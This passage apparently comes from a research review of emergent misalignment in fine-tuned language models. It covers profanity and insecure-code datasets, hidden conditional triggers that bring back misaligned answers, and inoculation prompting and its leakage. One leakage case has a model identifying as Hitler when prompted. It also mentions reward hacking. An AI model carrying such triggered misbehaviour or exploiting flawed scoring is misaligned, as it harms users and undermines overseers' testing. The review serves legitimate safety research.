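The closest test of training on offensive replies is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Its author had a language model rewrite answers about Wikipedia topics to include swearing without changing the facts. Two models then checked the rewrites for anything else objectionable, such as hostility towards the reader. The author fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the roughly 2,000 answers that passed.

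The model became much ruder in general. When someone said they were bored, it insulted them and asked what they were bored with. An automatic judge gave many such replies very low scores, even after the author had told it to ignore profanity. The author read the 75 lowest-scoring replies and considered only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. A model trained on the original polite answers gave no malicious replies.

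Swearing in the training data did spread to other behaviour, but most of the resulting behaviour resembled that of a person who swears a lot rather than the cartoonish villain that insecure code sometimes produces. A later note, *megasilverfist's shortform*, reports that the internal changes in these models fall into at least two distinct groups. This is one person's work on one small model, and relatives checked only 10 of the 75 judgements, so the exact proportions don't mean much.

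Even text that is odd but inoffensive may have some effect on a model trained on it. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a small OpenAI model fine-tuned on 200 correct but scatological answers, such as "Dog poo" for something found on a pavement. The model occasionally suggested mixing household cleaning products or said it wanted to hack government systems, and did so more often than a model trained on normal answers to the same questions.

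That comparison isn't quite fair, because the scatological training changed the model more. Loss on the scatological answers fell from about 6 to near 1, while loss on the normal answers fell from 3 to near 1. Owain Evans, who worked on the original insecure-code study, pointed out in the comments that even fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers in these tests.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, repeated the scatological experiment and found that 47 of 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned. After training on unusual tastes in art and music, the rate was 5.9%. Other researchers had reported a similar rate, 4.0%, for training on openly malicious code, which suggests that these tests partly measure how unusual the training data is.

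*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that results depend on the judge and on the cutoff score for misalignment, and that a model that appears misaligned may just have become worse at answering. For offensive dialogue, a judge that penalises swearing could easily score a change in style as a change in values, so a developer would have to score rudeness and harmful intent separately.

Real conversations may also be less risky than these artificial datasets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Bad advice that a model wrote for the experiment caused broad misalignment much more consistently.

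### How much bad data is enough

No percentage of bad examples in the training data seems to be safe, and the amount of misalignment measured depends heavily on whether the test resembles those examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

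The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to put their answers in a Python string, a format used in programming. With 20% insecure code in the training mix, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5%. For certain questions, adding more insecure code reduced misalignment, so a developer can't assume that the effect grows steadily.

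The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, models were trained on a mixture of normal recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards reduces misalignment, but it can also hide what remains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. However, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the programming format, about ten times as often as without it. That rate is still very low, so the extra training did remove most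 of the misalignment.

These findings suggest a particular danger for dialogue data, because insults in real conversations usually follow other insults, which makes a hostile message a natural cue for bad behaviour. A chatbot fine-tuned on mostly polite data with 5% offensive replies might pass every test that uses friendly messages and become abusive only with abusive users. None of these studies tested this, but a developer easily could by running the same general questions with and without a few hostile turns before them.

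### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to fine-tune on bad examples without teaching the model to behave badly by default. Each training example includes an added instruction to produce the bad behaviour, which the developer leaves out when the model is in use. Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

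In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on offensive replies. They took about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these replies, putting an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" before each post. They then gave the model new posts without that instruction and scored its replies with OpenAI's moderation tool.

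Four of the five instructions tested made the model less abusive than the usual alternative of training normally and asking for a respectful reply afterwards. The more strongly worded instructions worked better. The instruction to write a response that would "trigger a moderation API" failed, perhaps because the model hadn't learned what that meant. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, though the language model that judged them may just have given higher ratings to politer arguments.

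The paper explains the method with a simple formula. If T is how strongly a model shows some trait, such as abusiveness, then

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}})$$

T_before and T_after are how abusive the model is without the instruction, before and after training. T_data is how abusive the training replies are, and T_asked is how abusive the untrained model is when asked to be. k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary use.

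The Reddit replies had an average harassment score of 0.36. Suppose the starting model scores 0.05 normally and 0.30 when asked to be mean. Training with that instruction only has to raise the 0.30 by 0.06 to match the data. If k is 1, the model's normal score also rises by 0.06, to 0.11. Training without the instruction would have raised the normal score to 0.36.

The formula predicts that an instruction works best if it already makes the untrained model behave about as badly as the data. In the Reddit experiment, how much abuse an instruction produced before training correlated at 0.69 with how well it prevented abuse afterwards. The formula also predicts a side effect. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both playful and empathetic but instructed it only to be playful, it learned neither trait, because playful replies also tend to be empathetic. Inoculating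 against rudeness might similarly stop a chatbot from learning to be witty or direct.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a similar explanation of the effect: the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data containing insecure code, examples of a model cheating on tasks, or unusual aesthetic preferences. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

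### Where the behaviour leaks back

An instruction added to training data can become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that had previously caused it to identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name. This time they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data, and most of the resulting models identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But when they put the same instruction in the test prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

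Related wording also brought the behaviour back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the models claimed to be Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behaviour. A different inoculation instruction gave much better results, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

For models inoculated on insecure code, the triggers included harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce internal activity similar to the inoculation instruction's. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did, so searching for similar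 phrases would probably miss some triggers.

Training on the model's own replies reduces the leakage. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on wrong answers it had written, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Harmless and opposite instructions had no effect after training on its own answers. But this didn't work for every model, and it wouldn't apply to replies collected from Reddit or a chat log, because someone else wrote them.

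*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make the trigger narrower by adding clean examples under other instructions. Some of these instructions are neutral or unrelated, some ask for the opposite behaviour, and some quote the inoculation instruction but tell the model not to follow it. This teaches the model to produce the bad behaviour only when it is actually asked to.

Leakage was milder in the Reddit experiment in that the inoculated model was less abusive than the normally trained one even when asked to be mean. However, early tests suggested that this protection weakened with longer training. Adding the instruction to inoffensive Reddit replies also made the model worse at following other instructions.

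*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic's reports of using the method to train two large models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection during reinforcement learning when a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored.

### Inoculation compared with Safe and Unsafe labels

An inoculation instruction is much like an Unsafe label written in English. Both add something to the input that explains the bad reply, and both let the developer change the input when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues showed the similarity with a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, and the trained model answered in French when the instruction was absent. A developer could likewise add an instruction only to the examples with flagged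 replies.

The important difference is what the model has already learned when this training starts. Safe and Unsafe are new tokens whose meaning the model has to learn from the data, and fine-tuning may be too short for that. A model that can follow instructions has already learned what "mean and disrespectful" means. It also has a default behaviour, which the inoculated examples leave mostly unchanged. A developer can therefore drop the instruction, whereas a model pretrained with labels needs the Safe label every time.

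Inoculation also doesn't need a classifier, because the developer can add the same instruction to every example. Wichers and colleagues present this as an advantage over conditional training. But the developer has to know in advance what is wrong with the data, and a uniform instruction may suppress good qualities along with bad ones. Work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* suggests that part of the benefit may come from using any fixed instruction in training and then removing it. In the formula, k would then be below 1, so the model would carry over less of everything it learned. This can't be the whole effect, because unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in both 2025 papers.

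The game robot's training data already contained something similar, because Nyberg and colleagues put the requested mood in the input. Many of the rudest lines therefore probably followed a request to be impatient and provocative. If the models learned to respond to the requested mood, this may have kept some of the rudeness out of the other moods. GPT-2 and DialoGPT were not trained to follow instructions, so the effect was probably weak. Measuring the offensiveness of the generated lines separately for each mood would show whether the rudeness had spread to the encouraging lines.
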